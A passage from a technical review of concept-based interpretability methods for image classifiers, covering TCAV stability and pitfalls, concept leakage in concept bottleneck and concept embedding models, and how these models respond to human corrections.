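Stable CAVs make this problem worse in one respect. As the number of examples grows, even a tiny non-zero w · v will have the same sign in almost every run. The score will then be close to 0 or 1 and statistically significant, even though the concept barely matters. Reporting w · v and its variation between runs would be more informative.

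### The last hidden layer as a proxy

Aslam and colleagues use this result to save computation. Their method, E-TCAV, takes a difference-of-means CAV at the last hidden layer and uses the sign of w · v to estimate the TCAV score at the few layers before it. For networks with further non-linear steps near the end, such as the text classifier they tested, they take the CAV after the last such step.

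The estimate is useful only if the layers agree. Aslam and colleagues measure agreement as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two layers' TCAV scores. These are the results for ResNet-50, a common image network, with difference-of-means CAVs:

| Tested layer, counting back from the last hidden layer | Faces | Skin lesions | Synthetic shapes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
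| Second | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Third | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Fourth | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Fifth | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.24 |

Across all three image networks, 45 of the 60 values were above 0.75, which the researchers describe as strong agreement. But if the last hidden layer always scores 0 or 1, a layer that scored 0.5 for every concept would still have an agreement of 0.5. Values below 0.5 mean that the two layers tend to point in opposite directions, as they did in the earlier ImageNet layers. Those ImageNet results come from testing one concept, stripes, on several animal classes. On faces, DenseNet-121 had an agreement of only 0.20 in the layer just before the proxy.

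Aslam and colleagues recommend a support vector machine for ImageNet because it gave higher agreement between layers on that dataset. But a user can only find out which classifier gives higher agreement by calculating the scores at the earlier layers, which the proxy was meant to avoid. The scores at two layers can also agree because both CAVs contain the same unwanted concept.

E-TCAV cut the measured running time by a modest 13% to 32%. It could still be worthwhile for someone who recalculates scores many times during training, but for a one-off audit it saves little time and discards the differences between images that an earlier layer could show.

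### One CAV for several layers

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove the disagreement between layers by combining their CAVs. It compresses the CAVs from all the layers to a common length, aligns those that represent the same concept, and merges them into one global vector. It then converts this vector back into a direction for each layer and calculates TCAV scores as usual.

The scores vary much less as a result. For "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019, while the average score fell from 0.46 to 0.37.

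However, GCAV trains the merged vector by directly penalising differences between the layers' TCAV scores, so the lower variation shows that the training worked, not that the original differences were errors. If two layers really use different aspects of "dotted", GCAV hides this. A second penalty keeps the merged vector close to the original vectors, which limits the distortion but doesn't show which layer's score was right.

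GCAV may be more useful against tampering. He et al. altered the example photographs for "dotted" so that one layer represented them more like "striped". The ordinary TCAV score at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the GCAV score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, the ordinary score rose by 62% and the GCAV score by 43%, so the protection was only partial.

### The choice of comparison photographs

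Users usually choose the concept photographs with care and give little thought to the photographs they compare them with. Both sets determine the CAV. Schnoor and colleagues made this explicit in 2025 by treating the CAV as a random vector and deriving its mean and covariance. For the difference of means, these are

mean = μ₂ − μ₁

covariance = Σ₂/n₂ + Σ₁/n₁

where μ₂, Σ₂ and n₂ are the mean, covariance and number of the concept examples, and μ₁, Σ₁ and n₁ are the same quantities for the comparison examples. More examples shrink the covariance, but they leave the mean unchanged. If the comparison set is unsuitable, a larger sample from the same source only produces the unsuitable direction more precisely.

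In the earlier example of relative CAVs, averages of (5, 3) for striped photographs and (1, 1) for random ones gave the direction (4, 2) for "striped". If the comparison photographs instead show plain fabrics, with an average of (4, 0), the direction becomes (1, 3). In a network whose gradient is (1, −1), the sensitivity is 4 − 2 = 2 along the first direction and 1 − 3 = −2 along the second. Changing only the comparison photographs therefore changes the TCAV score from 1 to 0.

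Someone who controls the comparison set may also be able to change the explanation without touching the network. In a worst-case experiment, Schnoor and colleagues altered a CAV to raise or lower the sensitivities of chosen classes. They worked with activations instead of photographs, so the experiment shows how much a manipulated CAV can distort the results but not how easily someone could produce one.

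Wenkmann and Garreau note that the CAVs for one concept can also point in quite different directions when the concept photographs come from different collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, computed CAVs for 32 concepts from each of two labelled photograph collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Repeated runs on a single collection don't reveal such differences, so a user would need to repeat the test with another one.

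### Entangled concepts

A CAV for one concept may also include another. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement and studied it by training networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, triangles were the only red shapes. In the third, every triangle was red and no other shape was.

The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively similar in the first version, slightly similar in the second, and almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept in the third. CAVs for different colours tended to point away from each other, so the "red" CAV also partly meant "not blue" and "not green".

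For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers in the first version, as they should. In the second version, "red" did too. This can happen when the CAV for "red" points partly towards triangles. Suppose it is 0.8r + 0.6t, where r is the true direction for red, t is the direction for triangles, and the two are perpendicular. If moving along r has no effect on the class score and moving along t raises it at a rate of 2, the sensitivity to "red" is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If this holds for every image, "red" has a TCAV score of 1 even though the network doesn't use colour.

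Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably ignored colour, because it classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly. This is good evidence but not proof. The network clearly didn't need red to identify triangles, but because every red shape was a triangle, it could still have used red as additional evidence.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, removed this doubt by testing for a feature the network had never seen. They trained a network on photographs of skin lesions, then added the outline of a microscope lens to some of the test photographs. They varied how often the lens appeared on melanomas, so that the correlation between the two ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The network could not have learned to rely on the lens, so the lens's importance score should always have been close to zero. Instead, scores based on CAVs stayed high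 and fluctuated as the correlation changed.

In a second test, they added a timestamp that no network had seen in training. The importance scores of 18 concepts and classes added up to 100%, so an equal share would have been 5.6%. With CAVs from an ordinary classifier, the timestamp's importance ranged from 0.5% to 11%, depending on the test set. With a covariance-based CAV, which is equivalent to the difference of means for yes-or-no concepts, it was about 9%. The experiment suggests that a more stable CAV doesn't solve entanglement, although these are not ordinary TCAV scores.

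Rane and colleagues propose analysing all the concepts together. Their method, ICON, measures how much variation in a layer's activations each concept explains beyond what stronger concepts and the class label explain. ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation in the network's last two layers to the microscope lens, and less than 1% to the timestamp. In a network that identifies binge drinkers from brain scans, it attributed the prediction mainly to sex. Retraining on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated reduced accuracy from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to chance, which supports that result.

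ICON needs labels for all the relevant concepts, and it measures variation in the activations instead of sensitivity. It also can't separate concepts that always occur together, such as "red" and "triangle" in the third version of Elements, because the data contain nothing that distinguishes them. When two concepts explain the same variation, ICON assigns it to the stronger one by convention.

New examples can help where they are available. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all the examples from one class when looking for the direction of a misleading feature. To find a direction for "ruler", for example, a user would compare melanomas photographed with and without a ruler, so that the CAV doesn't also point towards melanoma. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) cut each concept out of its photograph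 before averaging the activations. This keeps the background out of the CAV, but it can't separate a triangle's colour from its shape.

### Position in the image

When a layer's activations form a grid, TCAV's classifier learns separate weights for each position, so if the stripes in the example photographs are always on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left".

Nicolson and colleagues check whether a CAV depends on position by calculating the length of the part of the CAV at each position, which they call its spatial norm. If the CAV doesn't depend on position, these norms are similar everywhere. Suppose a layer has two positions with two activations each, and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8) on the left and (0, 0) on the right. The spatial norms are 1 and 0, so the right position contributes nothing to the sensitivity.

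Users can also deliberately test whether a concept's position matters. For the class "striped triangles on the left", a CAV for stripes on the left had high scores, while the scores of a CAV for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. This correctly showed that the network treated the two sides differently. When position dependence is unwanted, users can flip the example photographs at random. Layers that average over all positions, such as the last hidden layer of many image networks, avoid most of the problem.

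### A melanoma classifier under these checks

Nicolson and colleagues applied their checks to a network that detects melanoma. They tested medical concepts, such as irregular streaks, and three features that should not matter: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. They used 70 images per concept.

With random comparison images, the classifiers for the medical concepts were 50% to 65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the comparison images were ones that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept. Many of the TCAV scores were consistent across layers, and irregular features tended to raise the melanoma score, as a doctor would expect.

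The scores looked plausible, but with the second comparison set, the CAVs for concepts with opposite meanings were often the most similar to each other. The CAV for regular blood vessels, for example, was more similar to the one for irregular blood vessels than to any other. The researchers suspect this happened because both CAVs used the same comparison images, and the pattern disappeared when they used random ones. They concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores.

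The classifiers for rulers and dark areas were far more accurate, at 80% to 90%, so their CAVs were more credible. Flipping the images at random improved the classifiers further and made more of the scores significant. But "ruler" raised the melanoma score in one layer and lowered it in another, and the ruler classifiers in those two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. The researchers had no good reason to trust one layer over the other, so they could not say whether rulers affected the diagnosis.

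## Whether concept embeddings carry more than their concepts

A CEM's embedding for "white wings" also contains information about the bird's species, as the clusters in the 2022 experiments showed. Researchers disagree about whether this extra information, called leakage, makes CEMs hard to interpret. Parisini and colleagues treat it as a serious fault. Espinosa Zarlenga, first author of the CEM paper, replies that accurate models often need leakage.

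The model in the earlier example, which recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, has no concept for whether the cancer has spread. It can make better recommendations by encoding signs of spread in its value for tumour grade, which should describe only how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. A doctor who takes that value to mean only grade will misunderstand the recommendation, and correcting the value may erase the information about spread.

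CAVs can also contain unwanted concepts, as with "red" and "triangle", but a network doesn't use its CAVs to make predictions. In a CBM or CEM, the label predictor can use whatever the concept representations contain.

### Task leakage and interconcept leakage

A concept's representation can contain more information than the concept's true label does. Extra information about the answer is called task leakage, and extra information about another concept is called interconcept leakage. In an example from Parisini and colleagues, a model learns tumour grade and tumour stage (how far the cancer has spread), and its representation of grade also contains information about stage.

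Suppose that half of all tumours are high-grade, half have spread, and the two are unrelated. Patients need intensive treatment if either is true. A CBM with a single concept, "high grade", gives these values:

| Tumour | Value for "high grade" | Right treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Low grade, no metastases | 0.1 | Standard |
| Low grade, metastases | 0.3 | Intensive |
| High grade, no metastases | 0.7 | Intensive |
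| High grade, metastases | 0.9 | Intensive |

Rounding these values gives the correct grade every time, so concept accuracy is 100%. The AUC is also perfect, because every high-grade tumour has a higher value than every low-grade one. Yet a label predictor that recommends intensive treatment for any value above 0.2 is always right, which would be impossible if its input were only the grade.

Parisini and colleagues measure task leakage with the concepts-task leakage score (CTL):

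CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ is the model's value for the concept, c is the true label and y is the answer. In the example, the treatment has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The true grade gives 0.31 bits of information about it, while the model's value gives all 0.81 bits. The CTL is therefore (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81, or about 0.62. If the difference is negative, the model has learned the concept badly, and the score is set to zero.

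The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares two concepts, i and j:

ICL = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Suppose the model also had a concept for metastases and always predicted it correctly as 0 or 1. The model's value for grade would still reveal whether the cancer had spread, which is 1 bit of information. The four possible values for grade have an entropy of 2 bits, and the two for metastases have an entropy of 1 bit, so the first term is 1/√2. The true labels for grade and metastases are unrelated, so the second term is zero and the ICL is about 0.71.

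Both scores are averages over all the concepts or pairs of concepts in a model. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) has since adopted them but scales ICL slightly differently.

A CBM can predict every concept correctly and still pass extra information to its label predictor. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on computer-generated shapes, one with ten times weaker concept supervision than the other. Both predicted the concepts and the classes with 100% accuracy. When true concept values replaced the predicted ones, the model with stronger supervision stayed at 100% class accuracy, but the other fell to about 33% because its label predictor relied on decimals that the true values don't contain.

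### Two earlier measures

In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and others proposed the oracle impurity score (OIS). They train a small network for each pair of concepts to predict one concept's true label from the other's learned representation, then compare the results with predictions made from the true labels alone. If a model's representation of grade predicts metastases with an AUC of 0.9 while the true grade gives only 0.7, the difference adds to the score. The niche impurity score (NIS) tests for information spread over several representations by predicting a concept from a group of representations that excludes its own.

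Parisini and colleagues tested the measures on CBMs that cannot leak. These models round each concept to 0 or 1, and their label predictors learn only from true concept labels. CTL and ICL were close to zero, as they should be, but OIS and NIS were not. OIS also varied a lot when the researchers repeated it on the same model, because each repetition trains new networks. NIS tended to fall as leakage rose.

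*Certified, Not Explained* (2026) suggests one reason OIS can be high without leakage. In five image models, between 54% and 60% of the squared score came from how well each concept's features predicted that same concept. A model can therefore get a high OIS just by predicting its concepts poorly.

### Leakage and corrections in CBMs

To check that their scores matter in practice, Parisini and colleagues compared them with how well CBMs respond to corrections. They measured each model's accuracy after correcting every concept, and subtracted it from that of a label predictor trained separately on the true concepts. A large gap means the model's label predictor relies on something other than the true concepts.

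On the bird dataset, this gap correlated with CTL at 0.72, ICL at 0.67 and OIS at 0.44. Across eight datasets, CTL's correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was always higher than OIS's. ICL did slightly worse than OIS on three of the eight, so the paper's statement that both new scores systematically outperform OIS is too strong.

A correlation of 0.72 means that CTL accounts for about half of the variation in the gap. The CBMs differed mainly in the strength of their concept supervision, and weak supervision might also harm a model's response to corrections in ways other than leakage. The correlations make CTL a useful warning sign but don't prove that leakage caused the poor responses.

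The same researchers found more leakage when they removed concepts (in 14 of 15 comparisons) and when the label predictor was too simple for the task (in 7 of 9). CBMs that passed on logits also leaked more than those that passed on probabilities, because a logit can carry more extra information. Stronger concept supervision reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. These results suggest that CEM may be prone to leakage, because it gives every yes-or-no concept a whole vector, often has a linear label predictor, and appeals most to people whose concept sets are incomplete.

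### Leakage in CEM's vectors

CTL and ICL don't work directly on concept embeddings. Estimates of mutual information depend on the number of dimensions, so subtracting an estimate for a yes-or-no label from one for a 16-number vector would give a misleading result. Parisini and colleagues instead calculated I(ĉ; y) / H(y) for the embeddings, averaged it over the concepts, and compared CEMs with one another. This indicates which CEMs' vectors contain more information about the task, but not how much of that information goes beyond the true concepts.

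CEMs with more task information in their vectors were more accurate at the task, but task accuracy showed no such relationship with concept accuracy. The embeddings of a single concept also formed clear clusters by class. Parisini and colleagues conclude that CEM relies heavily on task leakage. This fits the earlier finding that CEM's accuracy on birds barely fell when three-quarters of the concepts lost their labels.

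When Parisini and colleagues strengthened supervision by increasing the weight of the concept error and the rate of RandInt, leakage fell in the concept probabilities that CEM shows users, much as it does in a CBM. But each concept's vector, which the label predictor uses, came to contain more information about the other concepts, so stronger supervision did not solve the problem.

Some of that increase may be harmless. If white wings and white tails tend to occur together, a vector that represents wings more accurately will also predict tails better. Parisini and colleagues call the whole increase interconcept leakage without subtracting this expected part. But co-occurrence wouldn't explain an increase for unrelated concepts, which some of their synthetic datasets were designed to include.

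### A comparison with CBMs and ordinary networks

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage occurs because, as described earlier for CEM, nothing in training pushes a concept's representation to exclude information beyond that concept.

Leakage was measured by withholding some labelled properties from the models. One classifier then predicted a withheld property from the true concepts, and another predicted it from the true concepts plus the model's representations. The table shows how much the representations further reduced uncertainty about the property, as a percentage of its total uncertainty. All the withheld properties in this table are relevant to the task.

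| Dataset | Ordinary network | CBM | CEM | Minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (MPI3D) | 35.0 | 28.1 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| Synthetic shapes | 45.5 | 18.1 | 15.8 | 0.0 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 19.8 | 18.5 | 27.2 | 17.6 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Animals | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

CEM leaked clearly more than the CBM on two datasets, where it even kept more extra information than the ordinary network. On the other three, the differences between CEM and the CBM were within the margin of error. Almudévar and colleagues write that CEMs generally preserve the most extra information, but only some of the results in their table support this. The bird test may have been unable to detect much leakage, since the labelled bird attributes probably reveal most of the withheld ones.

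The results confirm that concept accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. On the everyday objects, the CBM and CEM both predicted 84.8% of concepts correctly, but CEM's representations revealed much more about the withheld properties.

CEM also kept information irrelevant to the task. It reduced uncertainty about a property unrelated to the answer by 15.5% on the robot arm images and 40.9% on the synthetic shapes, compared with 7.4% and 20.6% for the CBM. Missing concepts can't justify this kind of leakage. It may do little harm if the label predictor ignores it, but it makes the vectors harder to interpret.

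Almudévar and colleagues propose the minimal CBM in the table as a remedy. For a yes-or-no concept, training penalises the squared distance between the concept's representation and a target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Two white-winged birds have the same target for "white wings", so any difference between their representations of that concept increases the penalty. The table shows the version with the strongest penalty.

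Removing leakage reduced accuracy, as expected with incomplete concepts. With the strongest penalty, the minimal CBM scored 24.9% on the robot arm task, where the CBM and CEM scored about 100%. On birds it scored 73.5%, compared with 77.6% for the CBM and 77.5% for CEM. A weaker penalty gave 78.3% on birds but removed less leakage.

This study's results were more favorable to OIS than those of Parisini and colleagues. The rank correlation between OIS and the leakage measured here was between 0.66 and 0.90 on the five datasets. OIS may therefore help to rank models by leakage, even if its value can't show that a model has none.

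### Why a leaking CEM can respond well to corrections

If a CBM's predictions get worse when someone corrects its concepts, the model has probably leaked extra information through them. A model whose predictions don't get worse may still leak, especially if it is a CEM. Correcting a concept in a scalar CBM replaces the predicted value and erases any extra information encoded in it. In a CEM, c⁺ and c⁻ are still computed from the image after a correction, so they can still carry extra information.

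Suppose the first number in the embedding for "white wings" represents wing colour and the second indicates whether the bird is a gull. For one photograph, c⁺ is (1, 0.8) and c⁻ is (0, 0.8). Correcting the wing colour changes only the first number. The label predictor still receives the leaked information about gulls, so its accuracy can stay high however many concepts a person corrects.

Leakage can even make corrections look more effective. Suppose c⁻ is (0, 0.1) instead, and the model predicts a probability of only 0.1 that a white-winged gull has white wings. The second number in the embedding is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. When a birdwatcher corrects the probability to 1, that number rises to 0.8. The correction supplies the right wing colour, but it also gives the label predictor a stronger signal that the bird is a gull.

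Parisini and colleagues say alignment leakage occurs when aligned vectors contain more information about the answer than unaligned ones. The aligned vector is the one that matches the concept's true label, which is c⁺ for a white-winged bird and c⁻ for any other. This leakage may be a natural result of CEM's training, since c⁺ receives most of its task feedback from photographs in which the concept is present, and c⁻ from the others.

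The researchers found alignment leakage on the birds and on a small synthetic dataset, and it was stronger with more concept supervision and more frequent RandInt. They did not find it on two other synthetic datasets or on skin lesions. They suggest that similar mechanisms may help explain why CEM responds well to corrections, but they did not measure how much of the improvement comes from leakage and how much from the corrected concept.

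### The argument for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can be harmful but rejects the goal of eliminating it. Since complete concept sets are rare, eliminating leakage would make most concept-based models too inaccurate to use.

The proposal is to aim for benign leakage, which requires each concept's representation to have a part that changes when someone corrects the concept and a residual that doesn't.

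- **Sufficiency.** The residuals R contain all the information about the answer Y that the input X has and the true concepts C lack: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).
- **Localization.** The part that a correction changes, C̄ᵢ, adds as much information about the answer as the true concept does: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). Here Ĉ₋ᵢ means the representations of all the other concepts, and C₋ᵢ their true labels.

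In the earlier example of cats and dogs that both have fur and a tail, sufficiency means that the residuals contain whatever distinguishes a cat from a dog. Localization means that correcting "fur" changes the information about fur that the label predictor receives, because the residuals don't hold a second copy.

Espinosa Zarlenga encourages sufficiency with the full-intervention loss, which is the average task error when every labelled concept has its true value. If the label predictor can make the best possible use of its input, the lowest value this loss can reach is

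H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training can't change it. Lowering the loss therefore means raising I(Y; R | C), the information about the answer that the residuals add to the concepts. The proof measures error with cross-entropy and assumes that the corrected representations split cleanly into true concepts and residuals.

There is no such proof for localization. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it follows from a preference for simple solutions, because once the true value of "fur" is available in one place, learning to read it there is easier than encoding it again elsewhere. In one experiment, a network was trained without a penalty for concept errors, but the full-intervention loss repeatedly replaced the values of chosen units with true concepts. Those units came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of about 81%. This supports the idea,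 although the AUC is well below what concept supervision achieves.

It is also unclear how localization applies to CEM. CEM calculates the probability p from the vectors c⁺ and c⁻, so p adds no information once both vectors are known. If the localization test treats p as the part that changes and the vectors as the residual, which is the obvious choice, a CEM would fail for every concept that matters to the answer. A fairer test would need to divide the embedding differently.

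### The experiment on incomplete bird concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga's main test of benign leakage used a hybrid CBM rather than a CEM. This was the model mentioned earlier, with 22 labelled bird concepts and 500 free units, and its training included the full-intervention loss. The test compared this model with the independently trained CBM, which has the same concepts and almost no leakage.

| | Hybrid CBM | Non-leaking CBM |
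|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Average concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The hybrid predicted the concepts almost as well as the non-leaking model. To test whether it also used them similarly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models' label predictors. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five. Two non-leaking CBMs with different random seeds shared 4.45. A hybrid trained without the full-intervention loss shared only 2.01 with the non-leaking model.

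The match is impressive because the hybrid's label predictor could have given its largest weights to any of 522 inputs. But the comparison leaves out the combined effect of the smaller weights. Suppose a species has a weight of 2 for each of five concepts and 0.1 for each of the 500 free units. The five concepts can add at most 10 to its score, while the free units add 50 if each has a value of 1. The hybrid could therefore rank the concepts as the non-leaking model does and still base most of its answer on the free units.

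The accuracy gap of almost 26 percentage points also suggests that the free units matter a great deal. Espinosa Zarlenga's results show that a leaking model can use its concepts sensibly, but they don't show that the concepts explain most of its answers.

Later work weakened the claim that benign leakage is enough for useful corrections. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proved that a correction can do any amount of harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote the paper, as did Banerji, who worked on the leakage paper with Parisini.

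For example, suppose the correct answer is "yes" exactly when a concept is present. The model sometimes gets the concept wrong, but its residual marks those cases, and the label predictor reverses the concept's value whenever the mark is present, so every answer is right. If a person corrects a wrong concept, the mark remains, so the label predictor reverses the corrected value and gives the wrong answer.

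The full-intervention loss would penalise that model, but it covers only the case where someone corrects every concept. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the full-intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average task error. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error was at some point higher than with no corrections.

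These increases were small, and a further penalty on corrections that raise the error cut the share of affected orders to 51.4% with almost no loss of accuracy. The results apply only indirectly to CEM, because CEM swaps whole vectors while a hybrid leaves its free units unchanged.

### What the displayed concepts should explain

The technical dispute reflects a disagreement about what makes a model interpretable. Parisini and colleagues want the displayed concepts to account for the answer. If a CEM displays the same concept values for two birds but names different species, its explanation omits the reason for the difference. Espinosa Zarlenga requires only that the model predict the concepts accurately and that its answers respond to them as an expert's would, even if it also uses other information.

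A model's concepts can fully explain its predictions even when they aren't enough to determine the correct answers. For example, a Boolean CBM that has only "fur" and "tail" will often mistake cats for dogs, but those two values completely determine each prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga blurs this distinction in arguing that when concepts are missing, even a non-leaking model can't fully explain its predictions, so a partial explanation from an accurate model is the better choice. Someone who wants the best diagnosis may reasonably prefer the leaking model, while someone who has to check how a model reached its decision may prefer the non-leaking one, even if it is less accurate.

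*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that a model's concept values may fail to represent the concepts faithfully even without leakage, and that a label predictor may exploit leaked information even when the concept values are faithful. Showing that a CEM predicts its concepts well therefore doesn't establish how it uses them.

To test the stricter standard, researchers could train a separate model to predict a CEM's answers from its displayed concept probabilities alone. If that model matched 95% of the CEM's answers, the hidden information in the vectors would rarely affect those answers, but if it matched only half, a user who read the probabilities would be missing much of the explanation.

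Researchers could test the looser standard by repeating the comparison of weights. A CEM has no single weight for a concept, but the rate w · (c⁺ − c⁻) plays the same role for one photograph. Averaging this rate over the photographs of each species would rank the concepts for that species, and the ranking could be compared with a non-leaking CBM's. Variation in the rate between photographs would also matter, because an expert would not usually count white wings as evidence for a species in one photograph and against it in another.

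Alignment leakage needs a different test. When correcting "white wings", researchers could replace the photograph's own c⁺ with the average c⁺ of many white-winged birds. That average still represents white wings but contains little information about this particular bird. If the correction improved label predictions just as much, the improvement would be due to the concept itself. A much smaller improvement would suggest that leaked information had contributed, although the label predictor could also perform worse because the combination of vectors is unlike those it was trained on.

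Such tests would be easiest to interpret on data with a known rule, such as the artificial robots in *Measuring What Matters*. The dataset's designers choose which body parts determine a robot's type and can withhold the label for any of them, so they know how an expert would answer using the remaining concepts.

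## Correcting and steering models through concepts

People can act on a model through its concepts in three ways. They can correct a concept for one photograph, change how much a concept counts in every photograph, or push a network's activations along a concept direction. Researchers call all three "interventions", although they require different things from the person and can fail for different reasons. CEM was designed for corrections. TCAV only measures sensitivity, but directions like its CAVs can be used for all three.

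### Corrections on birds and faces

In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues simulated corrections by picking concepts at random and replacing the model's predictions with the dataset's labels. On the bird dataset, they replaced whole groups of mutually exclusive concepts at once, such as all the wing colours. CEM's accuracy rose clearly on both the bird and face datasets. The hybrid CBM started out accurate but soon fell behind even the scalar CBMs, because corrections hardly affected its answers. A CEM trained without RandInt responded much less to corrections than one trained with it.

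Exact figures come from Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, who repeated the test with more kinds of CBM. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after random corrections to a given share of the concepts:

| Task | Model | None | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, all concepts | Independent CBM | 60.3 | 80.0 | 92.2 | 99.0 |
| | Joint CBM | 75.0 | 83.2 | 92.3 | 96.4 |
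| | CEM | 79.0 | 84.1 | 89.7 | 96.8 |
| Birds, a quarter of the concept groups | Independent CBM | 44.8 | 48.2 | 54.4 | 69.5 |
| | Joint CBM | 59.7 | 60.9 | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| | CEM | 75.5 | 77.8 | 82.3 | 91.5 |
| Faces | Independent CBM | 24.3 | 25.6 | 27.8 | 29.4 |
| | Joint CBM | 24.2 | 25.2 | 27.2 | 29.4 |
| | CEM | 31.0 | 33.3 | 38.8 | 48.1 |

With all the bird concepts available, CEM was the most accurate model before any corrections, but both scalar CBMs were more accurate once half the concepts were set correctly. The 2022 paper's claim that corrections help CEM more than standard CBMs therefore doesn't hold for this task. The scores near 100% also overstate how good every model is, because the concept labels are assigned by species, so a full set of correct concepts nearly identifies the species.

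CEM's advantage is large when the concept set is incomplete. On the face dataset, both scalar CBMs stayed below 30% accuracy even with all six labelled attributes set to their correct values. CEM reached 48% because its vectors still held information about the two unlabelled attributes.

### Wrong corrections

Experts make mistakes, so the 2022 experiments also set concepts to wrong values. The Boolean and Fuzzy CBMs lost accuracy quickly. CEM lost little accuracy with a few errors, but got worse as they accumulated. The hybrid CBM was largely unaffected, as one would expect from a model that also doesn't respond to correct values.

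Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that CEM tolerates users' errors because even the vector for the wrong concept state carries information about the task. If someone mistakenly marks a gull's white wings as absent, the label predictor receives c⁻ instead of c⁺, but CEM computed both vectors from the photograph of the gull. The researchers see this tolerance as a reason to trust CEM with users who make mistakes.

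The same property can prevent a right correction from changing CEM's answer. In the earlier gull example, c⁺ was (1, 0.8) and c⁻ was (0, 0.8). Suppose the label predictor's weights for "gull" are (1, 3), and a rival species has a score of 2. With p at 1, the gull score is 1 + 2.4 = 3.4. If a birdwatcher sets p to 0, the score falls to 2.4, which is still higher than the rival's, so the answer is still "gull".

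That helps if the bird is a gull and the birdwatcher made a mistake. But if the bird is the rival species and the birdwatcher is right, the model has only partly used a correct value. The model does the same calculation in both cases, so its tolerance of errors can't be judged separately from its responsiveness to correct values.

### Training a model to use corrections

RandInt exposes CEM to corrections during training, but a wrong answer incurs the same penalty whether one concept or fifty have been corrected, so training gives the model no particular incentive to improve with more corrections. *Learning to Receive Help* introduced the intervention-aware CEM (IntCEM) to add that incentive.

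IntCEM has almost the same architecture as CEM, plus a small network that recommends which concept a person should check next. Each training step works as follows:

1. Correct a random selection of concepts, each with a probability of 0.25.
2. Let the recommending network choose further concepts one at a time, up to a maximum of six, and supply their true values.
3. Measure the task error before and after these further corrections, and give the later error more weight.

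The error after T further corrections is weighted 1.1ᵀ times as heavily as the error before them, or about 1.8 times for six corrections. The recommending network is trained to imitate a procedure that has access to the correct answer and always picks the concept whose correction would most increase that answer's probability.

With a random half of the bird concepts corrected, IntCEM reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with CEM's 89.7%. With all six face attributes corrected, IntCEM reached 70.0%, compared with CEM's 48.1%. Before any corrections, IntCEM was about one point less accurate than CEM on the birds and seven points more accurate on the faces. Each pass through the bird training data took about 60% longer with IntCEM.

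The 70% figure also shows how much information from outside the labelled concepts can contribute to accuracy. Six correct attributes still leave two unknown, and a model that guessed each of those correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, would get both right about 70% of the time. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspected that IntCEM exploits leakage, and found that its oracle impurity score was higher than CEM's on four of five tasks (50.9% against 40.6% on the faces). The higher scores fit the accuracy results, although the score can be high for other reasons, as described earlier.

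Choosing the right concepts to correct also helps. With a quarter of the bird concepts corrected, accuracy was 94.1% when the simulated corrections followed IntCEM's recommendations and 88.5% when they followed a random order. An older method, CooP, chooses concepts by considering how uncertain each one is and how much correcting it would change the answer. With half the face attributes corrected, accuracy was 65.5% using CooP and 62.0% using IntCEM's own recommendations, although the paper describes its recommendations as at least as good as CooP's. IntCEM's method is faster to run.

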